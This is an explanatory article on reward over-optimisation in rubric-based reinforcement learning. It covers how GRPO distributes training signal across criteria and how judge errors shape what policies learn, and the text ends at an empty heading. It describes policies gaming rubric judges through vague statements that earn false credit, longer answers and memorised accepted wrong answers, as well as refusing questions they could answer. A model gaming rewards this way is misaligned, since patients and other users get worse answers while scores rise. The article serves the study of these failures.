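# Reward over-optimisation in rubric-based reinforcement learning

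## What is a rubric reward, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. A second language model, the judge, checks each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric, and the weighted share of criteria it marks as met becomes the reward. Training then makes the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards more likely. The reward is a proxy for the answer's quality, so it can rise while quality stays flat or falls. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward stops meaning better answers. A related term, reward hacking, means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. With rubrics, the damage is often uneven, and a model can keep improving on qualities that were already good while others stall or get worse.

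### Training without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers. Each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Scoring is easy in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against tests. Answers to a question about chest pain can't be checked this way. For such questions, developers have mostly used a reward model, a network trained on large numbers of human choices between two answers. A reward model returns a single number without reasons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) points out that it tends to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

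Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, published that paper in July 2025, and much of the later work builds on it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the use of written principles in training back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on answers using one fixed set of principles. Gunjal and colleagues instead used a separate rubric for every prompt. They had stronger models write the rubrics from reference answers, for about 40,000 medical and science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. An answer earns five points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and two for explaining what the patient's base deficit indicates.

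On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, Gunjal and colleagues' best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten. That version showed the judge the whole rubric and took one overall mark. They also tested a weighted sum of separate verdicts, which they found easier to interpret but possibly brittle. Most later work has used the weighted sum anyway, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how that choice affects medical answers.

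Developers like rubrics partly because they can read them. If an answer scores badly, they can see which criteria it failed, then change a weight or add a criterion. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that preference data don't allow this, because the standard is spread over thousands of comparisons and never written down. Rubrics also help small judge models. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of several sizes pairs of answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

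The judge needs to be cheap because it grades so many answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per training step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 153,600 answers in a 300-step run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of reward hacking, also used a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks.

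### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and for each one the judge returns a yes or a no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such criteria atomic: the judge decides whether the answer meets the requirement, without deciding how well. The rubric reward of an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

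$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met in answer $i$ and 0 otherwise. With positive weights, the result lies between 0 and 1, and the division makes results comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

Papers differ in how they score faults. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an answer loses points for each listed fault it commits, the total is divided by the positive points available, and the score is kept between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead credits an answer for each listed fault it avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. If every weight is positive, both rules reduce to the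 formula above.

In an invented example of the formula, a person writes that their chest hurt after exercise and asks whether it can wait until morning. The policy produces 16 answers, the number Gunjal and colleagues sampled for each prompt, and the judge grades each answer on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answers that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A: urges urgent assessment | 5 | 16 of 16 |
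| B: lists warning signs | 3 | 14 of 16 |
| C: explains why exertion matters | 1 | 8 of 16 |
| D: gives correct aspirin advice, with its exceptions | 5 | 0 of 16 |

Brevity matters too, since a frightened person at night needs the main point quickly, but no criterion mentions it.

The weights add up to 14. An answer that calls for urgent assessment, lists the warning signs and explains why exertion matters, but leaves out aspirin, gets a reward of (5 + 3 + 1) / 14, or about 0.64.

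### From a reward to an update

Whether 0.64 is good depends on what else the policy produced. The usual training algorithm in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt, which together form the rollout group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

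$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, 16 here. The older algorithm, PPO, needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. The original version adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but some rubric-based runs leave this penalty out.

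In the example the mean reward is 0.58. The standard deviation depends on which answers meet which criteria together, so suppose that half of the 14 answers with warning signs also explain exertion, and so does one of the two answers without them. The standard deviation is then 0.079, and the group looks like this:

| Criteria met | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7 | 0.64 | +0.79 |
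| A and B | 7 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.43 | −1.91 |
| A only | 1 | 0.36 | −2.81 |

Seven answers urge urgent assessment and list the warning signs, but they score just below the mean and so come out slightly negative. The update pushes slightly against every token in them, including the sentence that tells the person to get help. *CriPO* (2026), a paper on this weakness, attributes it to combining several verdicts into one reward, because the algorithm then cannot tell how each part of the answer affected the reward and may penalise useful behaviour.

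Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Meeting criterion C adds only 0.07 to an answer's reward but 0.90 to its advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this increases advantages on questions where the rewards in a group hardly vary.

### Saturated, informative and unreachable criteria

Criterion A has the joint highest weight in the rubric but no effect on the advantages. It adds 5/14 to each of the 16 rewards and therefore to their mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. Raising its weight to 50 would not change the advantages, because the larger divisor would shrink the differences between rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor. Criterion D also has no effect, since it adds nothing to any reward.

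*RuACT* (2026), which proposes a way to recover such criteria, sorts criteria by the share of the group's answers that meet them. A criterion is saturated if the judge marks it as met in every answer, unreachable if the judge marks it as met in none, and informative if the judge marks it as met in some but not all. When a criterion describes a fault to avoid, an answer meets it by avoiding the fault. Only informative criteria have contrast, which means their verdicts vary within the group, and a criterion without contrast gives no training signal. In the example, A is saturated and D is unreachable, so the policy can learn only from B and C in this group.

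This is common. *RuACT* reports 122,768 observations from medical training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each covering one criterion in one group of answers. The criterion was saturated in 35.69% of them and unreachable in 25.19%, so the answers differed on the criterion in only about 39%.

The labels "unreachable" and "saturated" describe one group of answers at one moment in training, so a criterion can change state as the policy changes or even with a fresh sample. "Unreachable" sounds more final than it is. *RuACT* took criteria that none of eight answers had met and sampled again from the same untrained model. At least one new answer succeeded for 17% of those criteria with 32 samples, and for 21% with 64. *CriPO* calls this state "unexplored", which is arguably a better name. When a criterion is "saturated", all 16 answers received a yes, but they may not be equally good. For example,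 one might open with the advice to seek help tonight and another might mention it in the ninth paragraph.

### Where the reward and the quality come apart

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misreads an answer and marks a criterion as met when a more careful judge would not, or because the rubric omits something that matters to the reader. It can also be wrong when the judge and rubric are both sound, because it adds up the scores and so lets an answer make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones.

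Suppose one of the 16 answers had included "aspirin may help, though not everyone should take it". A judge might mark criterion D as met, although the answer gives no exceptions. That would be false credit, which is a "met" verdict that a better judge or a human would reject. To isolate such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues have a panel of three stronger models grade the same answers against the same rubric, so any gap between the panel's score and the original judge's score comes from the judging.

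A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out brevity. A 100-word answer and a 1,000-word answer that both meet A, B and C receive the same reward, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues look for such gaps in rubrics by asking strong judges to compare answers twice, once using the rubric and once without it.

To fix a rubric by adding criteria, the person or model writing it has to foresee what will go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the penalty criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on a HealthBench subset, the same as when the penalties were included. They suspect that the penalties were too general to catch much, since writing a good one requires anticipating the model's most common or serious failures.

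A weighted sum can let minor criteria make up for failing an important one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that a weighted sum captures fine differences between answers, but criticises it for treating all gains as "mutually compensatory". Weights offer some protection. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer that met only B and C would score 4/14, less than the 5/14 for an answer that met only A. But if the rubric had two more one-point criteria, such as a reminder to rest and a suggestion to keep a symptom diary, an answer that met B, C and both new criteria would score 6/16 without urging assessment, while an answer that only urged assessment would score 5/16. The same can happen with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for their weighted sum, where an essential criterion counts 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional criteria outweigh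 one essential criterion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which was no larger than the noise, since merely paraphrasing an answer moved it by about one point. The experiment shows which edits raise the reward, but a policy may not find them during training. In one answer from a trained policy, however, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

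## Where does the training signal go once some criteria are met?

In the chest-pain example, all 16 answers urge urgent assessment, and that one criterion supplies more than half of every answer's reward. Yet it provides no training signal in this group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to both. Training is more likely to keep working on criteria that nearly every answer meets, and on aspects of an answer that many criteria cover, while neglecting others.

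### Splitting the advantage by criterion

Because the reward is a sum over criteria, the advantage is one too. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, a paper on training models to carry out tasks across several software services, derive this in an appendix. Let $p_j$ be the pass rate of criterion $j$, meaning the share of the group's answers that meet it. An answer earns $\sum_j w_j c_{ij}$ points, and the group's average is $\sum_j w_j p_j$ points. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

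$$A_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the points within the group. The rubric's total weight cancels out.

Each criterion therefore contributes its weight times the gap between this answer's verdict and the group's pass rate. For saturated and unreachable criteria that gap is zero, so they contribute nothing, whatever their weight.

In the chest-pain group $s$ is 1.11 points, and the terms are as follows:

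| Criterion | Added to the advantage if met | Added if not met |
|---|---|---|
| A: urges urgent assessment | 0 | no such answer |
| B: lists warning signs | +0.34 | −2.36 |
| C: explains why exertion matters | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| D: gives correct aspirin advice | no such answer | 0 |

An answer that meets B but not C gets 0.34 − 0.45, or −0.11, which is why the seven answers that urged assessment and listed the warning signs came out slightly negative. Training still favours listing the warning signs overall in this group. The advantages of the 14 answers that list them add up to +4.7, and those of the two that don't add up to −4.7.

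### How much each criterion contributes

A criterion's signal share is the fraction of the variance in the group's rewards that comes from that criterion. A yes-or-no verdict with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and multiplying the verdict by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight. If the verdicts on different criteria are uncorrelated, their variances simply add up, so

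$$\text{share}_j = \frac{w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_k w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ measures contrast. It peaks at 0.25 when half of the answers meet the criterion, falls to 0.11 when 14 of 16 do and 0.06 when 15 of 16 do, and is zero when all or none do. In the example, half of the answers with warning signs explain exertion, and so do half of those without. B and C are therefore uncorrelated, so the formula applies exactly.

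| Criterion | Share of the rubric's weight | Signal share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 0% |
| B | 21% | 80% |
| C | 7% | 20% |
| D | 36% | 0% |

So 71% of the rubric's weight has no influence on this update, and most of the signal comes from B, which 14 of the 16 answers already meet. C has more than twice as much contrast as B, but B contributes more because its squared weight is nine times C's.

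The formula does not favour criteria that are usually met over those that are rarely met, since a criterion that 2 of 16 answers meet has the same contrast as one that 14 of 16 meet. An important criterion that the policy never meets contributes no signal, but a single success can make it the main source of signal in its group. Suppose that one of the seven answers meeting A, B and C also gave correct aspirin advice. D's share of the signal would jump from zero to 54%, B's would fall to 34%, and that answer's advantage would rise from +0.79 to +3.09. The jump would be just as large if the judge had credited the aspirin advice by mistake.

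### When a criterion's signal points the wrong way

Verdicts on different criteria are often correlated. For example, an answer that does well on one criterion may do badly on another. A criterion's share is then the covariance between its weighted verdicts and the total points, divided by the variance of the total points. These shares still add up to 100%, but one can be negative if answers that score higher on that criterion tend to earn fewer points overall.

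*CriPO* gives an example with four answers and four criteria, here labelled P to S:

| Answer | P (3 points) | Q (3 points) | R (1 point) | S (1 point) | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | – | – | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | met | – | met | – | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | – | met | met | – | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | met | – | – | – | 3 | −1.15 |

Both answers that meet R have negative advantages because each misses a three-point criterion that answer 1 meets. The update therefore discourages meeting R, along with everything else those answers do. *CriPO* calls R a suppressed criterion. A criterion is suppressed if the advantages of the answers that meet it sum to less than zero, or if they sum to exactly zero and no more than half of the group meets it.

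The sum of those advantages always has the same sign as the criterion's covariance with the total, so a criterion with a negative sum also has a negative signal share. In the four-answer group, the shares are 95% for Q, 16% for P, −11% for R and zero for S. P and Q have equal weights, and their shares differ this much only because of which other criteria their answers met.

*CriPO* reports that throughout Qwen3-4B's training on the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues, more than 25% of samples contained at least one suppressed criterion, with an average of over 1.2 in those samples. The count treats a sum just below zero the same as a strongly negative one. In a small group, a sum can also be negative by chance, and the same criterion may get a positive sum the next time the policy answers the prompt. The count therefore shows that updates often push against a listed criterion, but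 not that the policy ends up worse at it.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Now suppose that every criterion has the same verdict in all 16 answers, except one criterion of weight $w$ that a single answer fails. Fifteen answers have the same total and the last has $w$ points fewer. The failing answer lies $15w/16$ below the group's mean, and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{15}/16$. Its advantage is therefore

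$$\frac{-15w/16}{w\sqrt{15}/16} = -\sqrt{15} \approx -3.87$$

When the answers in a group of 16 differ on only one criterion, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels that criterion's weight. If one answer omits a one-point tip about resting, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. These values are the same if it omits a five-point instruction to seek help instead. Without the division, the five-point omission would count five times as much as the one-point omission.

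The division also fixes the average squared advantage at 1 in any group whose rewards vary. This average is therefore the same whether the answers differ on one minor criterion or on every criterion. As the policy meets more of a rubric's criteria in every answer, the advantages come to depend only on the criteria that still vary. In the original chest-pain group, failing to list the warning signs lowers an answer's advantage by 2.36. If every answer explained exertion and only one omitted the warning signs, that answer's advantage would be −3.87.

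The training signal from a nearly solved prompt thus stays at full size until the last difference between the answers' scores disappears, rather than fading gradually, and that can take a long time. If the policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, 56% of groups of 16 answers will still contain at least one failure. At 99%, 15% of groups will. Likewise, a criterion that the policy meets 1% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups. If only one answer succeeds and nothing else varies, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87.

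Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This prevents a weight from cancelling completely, but the difference is negligible unless the rewards are almost identical.

Because the answers in a group share a standard deviation, a change to one answer's score also changes every other answer's advantage. In the example where one answer newly met D, the advantages of the six others that met A, B and C would drop from +0.79 to +0.31, even though those answers had not changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, observed this effect when they took groups of answers from a GRPO run on Qwen3.5-9B and had the same grader score each group twice. When the two scorings differed, the advantages shifted together across the group, including those of answers whose scores had stayed the same.

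### How often criteria lose their contrast

*RuACT* gives the most detailed counts, with criteria lacking contrast about 61% of the time. The counts cover 12,800 groups, averaging 9.6 criteria each, from a 200-step run on medical questions. Each step used 64 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, and a larger open model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. In a typical group, between three and four criteria were saturated, between two and three were unreachable, and fewer than four could give the policy a training signal.

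Nearly every group (99.06%) had at least one criterion without contrast, and 75.06% had both a saturated and an unreachable one. During training, the share of groups with a saturated criterion rose only from 88.75% to 91.48%, and the share with an unreachable one stayed near 84% even as the policy improved. That steady share is hard to interpret because the run drew on about 17,900 training questions and probably showed each one to the policy at most once, so the early and late figures describe different questions.

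Whether a criterion counts as saturated or unreachable depends on how many answers the policy produces in each group. If the policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, the criterion looks saturated in 43% of groups of eight but in only 19% of groups of 16. *RuACT*'s rates would probably be lower with larger groups. They also come from a small model and one medical dataset, and depend on a single judge's verdicts.

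Two smaller tests in the same paper help explain why contrast disappears. For saturated criteria, the researchers asked an independent judge to score each answer between 0 and 1 on how well it met the requirement. The scores varied in 71% of cases, against 29% for unreachable criteria. Answers that the training judge had all marked "yes" therefore often differed in quality, although even a slight difference in score counted as variation. For unreachable criteria, the researchers took 100 question-criterion pairs and added the missing requirement to the prompt. The untrained model then met it 91.25% of the time, up from 1.13%, so it could usually meet the requirement but rarely did so unprompted.

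In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined whether the criteria that people consider important are also the ones with contrast. They sampled answers to 1,300 prompts from Qwen3-VL (4 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) before any rubric training. Some prompts came from HealthBench and the rest from the researchers' own dataset of questions about images, for which people wrote and weighted the criteria. GPT-5.4-mini judged every answer on every criterion.

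Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, depending on the model and dataset, and between 20% and 33% were unreachable. A criterion's weight had essentially no correlation with its contrast, and roughly half of the criteria in the highest weight class had no contrast. A high weight therefore gives a criterion a large share of the signal if its verdicts vary, but doesn't make them more likely to vary. The pattern held for both models and both datasets, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of medical questions. However, it was found in models at the start of training, so it gives little evidence about which criteria lose contrast later.

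Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained Qwen3-8B both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics, switching between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. At five points in training, they used the same 100 prompts to measure the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward, so that the prompt gave no signal. That share was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The model's average score on five benchmarks hardly changed between steps 500 and 1,000, from 60.8 to 61.0.

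With their own method, which retrains the rubric writer when rewards stop varying, the rate was 24.5% over the whole run. They found that in most of the lost groups, all the answers scored high. So prompts that the policy handles well do drop out of training, as the formula implies, and the update comes from the remaining prompts. But we can't tell from the study which criteria were responsible, because its judge gave each answer one overall score. The judge also had only 1.7 billion parameters, and may have given equal scores to answers that a more discerning judge would have separated. With a weighted sum of verdicts, a complete tie occurs only if every criterion is constant or the differences cancel exactly, so these rates aren't comparable with *RuACT*'s.

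### What it means for training to concentrate

The claim that training concentrates on criteria already met could refer to their weight in the score, their share of the training signal, or the effort that goes into a broad quality that many criteria measure.

The agent that Yang and colleagues trained averaged about 73% with partial credit on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks across several applications, but it completed only 32% of the tasks in full. They also report that rubric scores were already high before reinforcement learning began, because the model met most of the easy criteria, and that the reward was then hard to raise further.

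Tyagi and colleagues report a similar figure: 45% to 51% of what they call "training pressure" went to criteria that could not affect the policy. They measure a criterion's pressure as its share of the weight within its category, such as truthfulness or style, so a saturated criterion can have high pressure and no signal. With a plain weighted sum, the saturated criterion's weight has no effect. It does matter if the reward weights every category equally, as one of the rewards in their experiments does. Suppose the accuracy category has two five-point criteria, one of them saturated, and the style category has a single five-point criterion. Meeting the unsaturated accuracy criterion raises the accuracy score by 0.5, while meeting the style criterion raises the style score by 1. If both criteria have the same contrast, the style criterion gets four times the signal.

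As a statement about signal, the claim is false for saturated criteria but can hold for nearly saturated ones, especially if their weights are high or nothing else in the group varies. As a criterion's pass rate approaches 100%, its signal shifts to the other criteria that still vary. In any one group, the neglected criteria are those that no answer has met, and they receive none of this signal.

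The policy can still learn some of these criteria. *RuACT* tracked 931 criteria, from 331 training questions, that were unreachable at the start. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, at least one of eight new answers met 35.02% of them. In the paper's test of the untrained model, even 32 new answers per question met only 17% of unreachable criteria. The improvement presumably came from training on other questions, where some answers may meet similar criteria. However, one success in eight is a low standard, and all eight answers still failed nearly two thirds of the criteria.

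The claim is most plausible when it refers to broad qualities, or quality dimensions. A dimension's signal share is the sum of its criteria's shares, so a dimension with many criteria starts with an advantage. It also rarely lacks contrast on all of them at once. In *RuACT*'s data, a criterion had contrast about 39% of the time. If every criterion had contrast at that rate independently, a dimension with ten criteria would have some signal in 99% of groups, compared with 39% for a dimension with one criterion. The policy could keep improving its coverage of medical facts even if most answers already covered them well, while getting only occasional signal about tone.

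Positive correlation among criteria for the same quality increases that quality's share of the training signal. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria about completeness and one about tone, each with a pass rate of one half. If all the verdicts are independent, completeness accounts for 91% of the signal. If every answer meets either all ten completeness criteria or none, that share rises to 99%, because the ten points rise and fall together.

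Tyagi and colleagues' dataset of image questions covers some categories much more than others. Visual perception accounts for 32.4% of its 84,403 criteria, and style and presentation for 2.8%. Style criteria also have the lowest average weight, 2.30, compared with 3.40 for perception. In one of the training runs, style had the lowest average contrast too, at 0.080, while every other category was between 0.090 and 0.097. Style contributes about 1% of the total signal under a plain weighted sum, if each category's contribution is estimated by multiplying its number of criteria by its squared average weight and its contrast. This estimate is rough because it ignores correlations, the spread of weights within each category and the rescaling of each group.

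Style was also the category in which the choice of reward made the least difference, with all three rewards ending within about a point of each other. The researchers attribute this to the base model already passing most style criteria, which would be direct evidence that training does little for a quality whose criteria are mostly met. However, their plot of scores by category fits poorly with this explanation, since the style score stays around one half throughout training, which means many style criteria still fail. Style may have changed little because answers to the same prompt tended to share the same stylistic faults.

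### From signal to learning

A large signal share does not guarantee a large change in the policy. *CompoWorld*'s appendix extends the derivation to the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the model's parameters. Each answer has its own gradient, pointing towards parameters that would make the answer more probable. A criterion's contribution is the average of these gradients over the group, each multiplied by the gap between the answer's verdict and the pass rate. The gradients reinforce each other if the answers that meet the criterion do so in similar ways, but much of the contribution cancels out if those answers have little in common. *CompoWorld* therefore cautions that a criterion with a larger weight need not produce a larger gradient.

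Suppose, as a simplification, that a separate parameter sets the log-odds of meeting each criterion. The push on each parameter is then proportional to $w\,p(1-p)$, in which the weight is not squared. In the chest-pain group, B would get 57% of the push and C 43%, compared with signal shares of 80% and 20%. A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each criterion, and learning to list warning signs may also change how it explains exertion. Huang and colleagues found that similar shifts in the advantages could produce updates of different sizes and directions at different stages of training. Sometimes the two scorings of the same answers led to updates that pointed partly in opposite directions.

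Each published measurement captures part of signal share. *RuACT*'s counts show how often that share is zero, and *CriPO*'s show how often a criterion gets a non-positive total despite some successes. Tyagi and colleagues report weights and contrast, but their "pressure" figure omits contrast. None of these figures gives the fraction of reward variance that comes from each criterion or dimension. Calculating it requires only the weights and the individual verdicts for each group, both of which are already produced by any training run that adds up separate verdicts.

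## What does the policy learn when the judge makes mistakes?

The signal shares in the last section assume that every verdict is correct. When the judge makes mistakes, verdicts can vary for reasons unrelated to the answers' content, and GRPO turns that variation into advantages. Mistakes can create a training signal on a criterion that every answer already meets. They can also make it look as if the policy has learned to meet a criterion that none of its answers meet.

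### Answers that the judge wrongly fails

In the chest-pain example, all 16 answers meet criterion A. Suppose the judge overlooks their advice to seek urgent assessment at random, 5% of the time. It gets all 16 verdicts right only 44% of the time ($0.95^{16}$), so in 56% of groups it wrongly fails at least one answer. Putting a pass rate of 95% for A into the formula for signal share gives the following:

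| Criterion | Signal share with a perfect judge | Signal share if the judge wrongly fails 5% on A |
|---|---|---|
| A: urges urgent assessment | 0% | 49% |
| B: lists warning signs | 80% | 41% |
| C: explains why exertion matters | 20% | 10% |
| D: gives correct aspirin advice | 0% | 0% |

About half of the signal now comes from criterion A, on which the answers don't differ. The share is so large because the formula squares A's weight of five. If A had a weight of one, the same errors would account for less than 4% of the signal.

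A judge's mistake can drastically change a single answer's advantage. If the judge wrongly fails one of the seven answers that meet A, B and C, that answer drops from nine points to four, and its advantage falls from +0.79 to −2.60, the lowest in the group. The advantage of the weakest answer, which only urges assessment, rises from −2.81 to −1.92. The group's standard deviation rises from 1.11 to 1.47 points, which shrinks the contributions of B and C to every advantage by about a quarter.

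Such mistakes matter more as the policy improves, because the judge's errors are the only signal left on prompts that the policy has fully solved. If all 16 answers meet every criterion and the judge wrongly fails one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had really left something out.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

If the errors are random, these updates mostly cancel out. The wrongly failed answers are then a random sample of the answers that meet the criterion. One update pushes against a long answer and another against a short one, so over many groups the updates don't consistently discourage any particular habit.

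The criterion itself keeps its direction but loses some strength. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a share $\alpha$ of the answers that meet a criterion and wrongly credits a share $\beta$ of those that don't. The average verdict is $1-\alpha$ for an answer that meets the criterion and $\beta$ for one that doesn't, so on average meeting it raises the verdict by

$$1-\alpha-\beta$$

instead of by 1. With 5% wrongly failed and 10% wrongly credited, the criterion keeps 85% of its pull. Random errors therefore slow learning down and make it less steady, but they would have to affect more than half of all verdicts, roughly speaking, before they taught the opposite of the criterion.

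Errors that depend on some feature of the answer behave differently. Suppose half of the answers are long, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of the short ones on criterion A but none of the long ones, perhaps because long answers repeat the advice. The overall error rate is still 5%, but a long answer earns half a point more on average than a short one that meets the same criteria, as if the rubric included a length criterion worth half as much as the one for explaining exertion.

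A half-point bias toward long answers would be hard to detect in any one group of 16, because the score gap between long and short answers would also vary by chance by about half a point from group to group. Averaged over 100 groups, that chance variation would shrink to about 0.05 points, while the average gap would stay at about half a point.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested both kinds of error in a simpler setting. Its 814 runs used GRPO to train a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

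One of their graders made errors with no pattern. It converted each pair of question and answer into an arbitrary number and accepted a wrong answer if the number fell within a fixed 35% of the possible values. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted and learned nothing that carried over to new questions. It could memorise them because the grader always gave the same answer the same verdict, and could not have done so if the errors were random each time.

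When the judge's errors followed a pattern, the policy did learn them and apply them to new questions. A grader that favoured long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Another case involved the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama correctly answered twelve questions of this kind among the 750 used for training, but a judge that Yue and Vance had set to accept only 35% of answers rejected eleven of the twelve. Llama was then tested on 187 former-state questions that were not in the training set and that it had answered correctly before training. It now answered "I don't know" to 98% of them, but it still answered questions about present-day capitals.

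Yue and Vance tested whether the twelve verdicts were the cause by copying a judge's rejections and changing only those twelve by hand. Llama refused 31% of new former-state questions when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. In a milder version, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

The policy also exaggerated differences in how the judge treated different kinds of question. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama it trained refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day states. The overall number of known answers refused would not have shown this. Policies trained by these judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were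 trained with a grader that rejected answers at random.

The effect may be smaller in rubric training, where a reward combines many verdicts and the policy can't collect half marks by declining to answer. Yue and Vance also deliberately made their judges unusually strict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) injected known biases into a rubric judge and reproduced reward hacking under controlled conditions. They chose the biases themselves because several act at once in ordinary runs, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited.

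### How false credit hides an unmet criterion

False credit, a wrong "met" verdict, is the opposite error. In the chest-pain group, one answer urges assessment and explains exertion but lists no warning signs, and its advantage is −1.91. Suppose it adds a vague sentence about aspirin that names no exceptions, and the judge wrongly marks criterion D as met. The answer then has 11 points, the most in the group, and its advantage rises to +2.19. The update favours both the vague sentence and the omission of warning signs.

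If the policy then learns to include that sentence in every answer, the judge will mark D as met in all 16, although none of them meets it. With no other change, the mean reward rises from 0.58 to 0.94, and D looks saturated.

When the judge wrongly credits every answer with meeting D, the problem is harder to correct through training than when every answer fails D. If they all fail, the first answer to give correct advice gets a large advantage. With false credit, an answer that finally lists the exceptions gets the same verdict as the others, so D adds nothing to its advantage and does not reinforce the improvement. The training records still show D as met.

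*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a form of false credit called "Vacuous Credit", where the required content is entirely missing. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only states that guidelines differ between regions and gives no check-up schedule, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. A policy can earn this credit with cautious, general statements that don't answer the patient's question.

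Fan and Yoon tested how much the judges' verdicts depended on the required content. They took 1,000 answers from training that had received credit and had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything the criterion asked for and kept the general statements, and the other did the reverse.

| Training judge | Credits kept after removing the required content | Credits kept after removing general statements |
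|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Even the better judge still credited more than two thirds of the criteria after the relevant content was removed. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the editing model may have left traces of the content. The judges also withdrew 5% to 7% of credits after an edit that shouldn't matter (second column), so removing the required content accounts for a drop of only about 11 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with GPT-5.4-mini.

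Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. Three stronger models then regraded the answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. The training reward rose while the scores from the stronger models fell.

### How false credit grows during training

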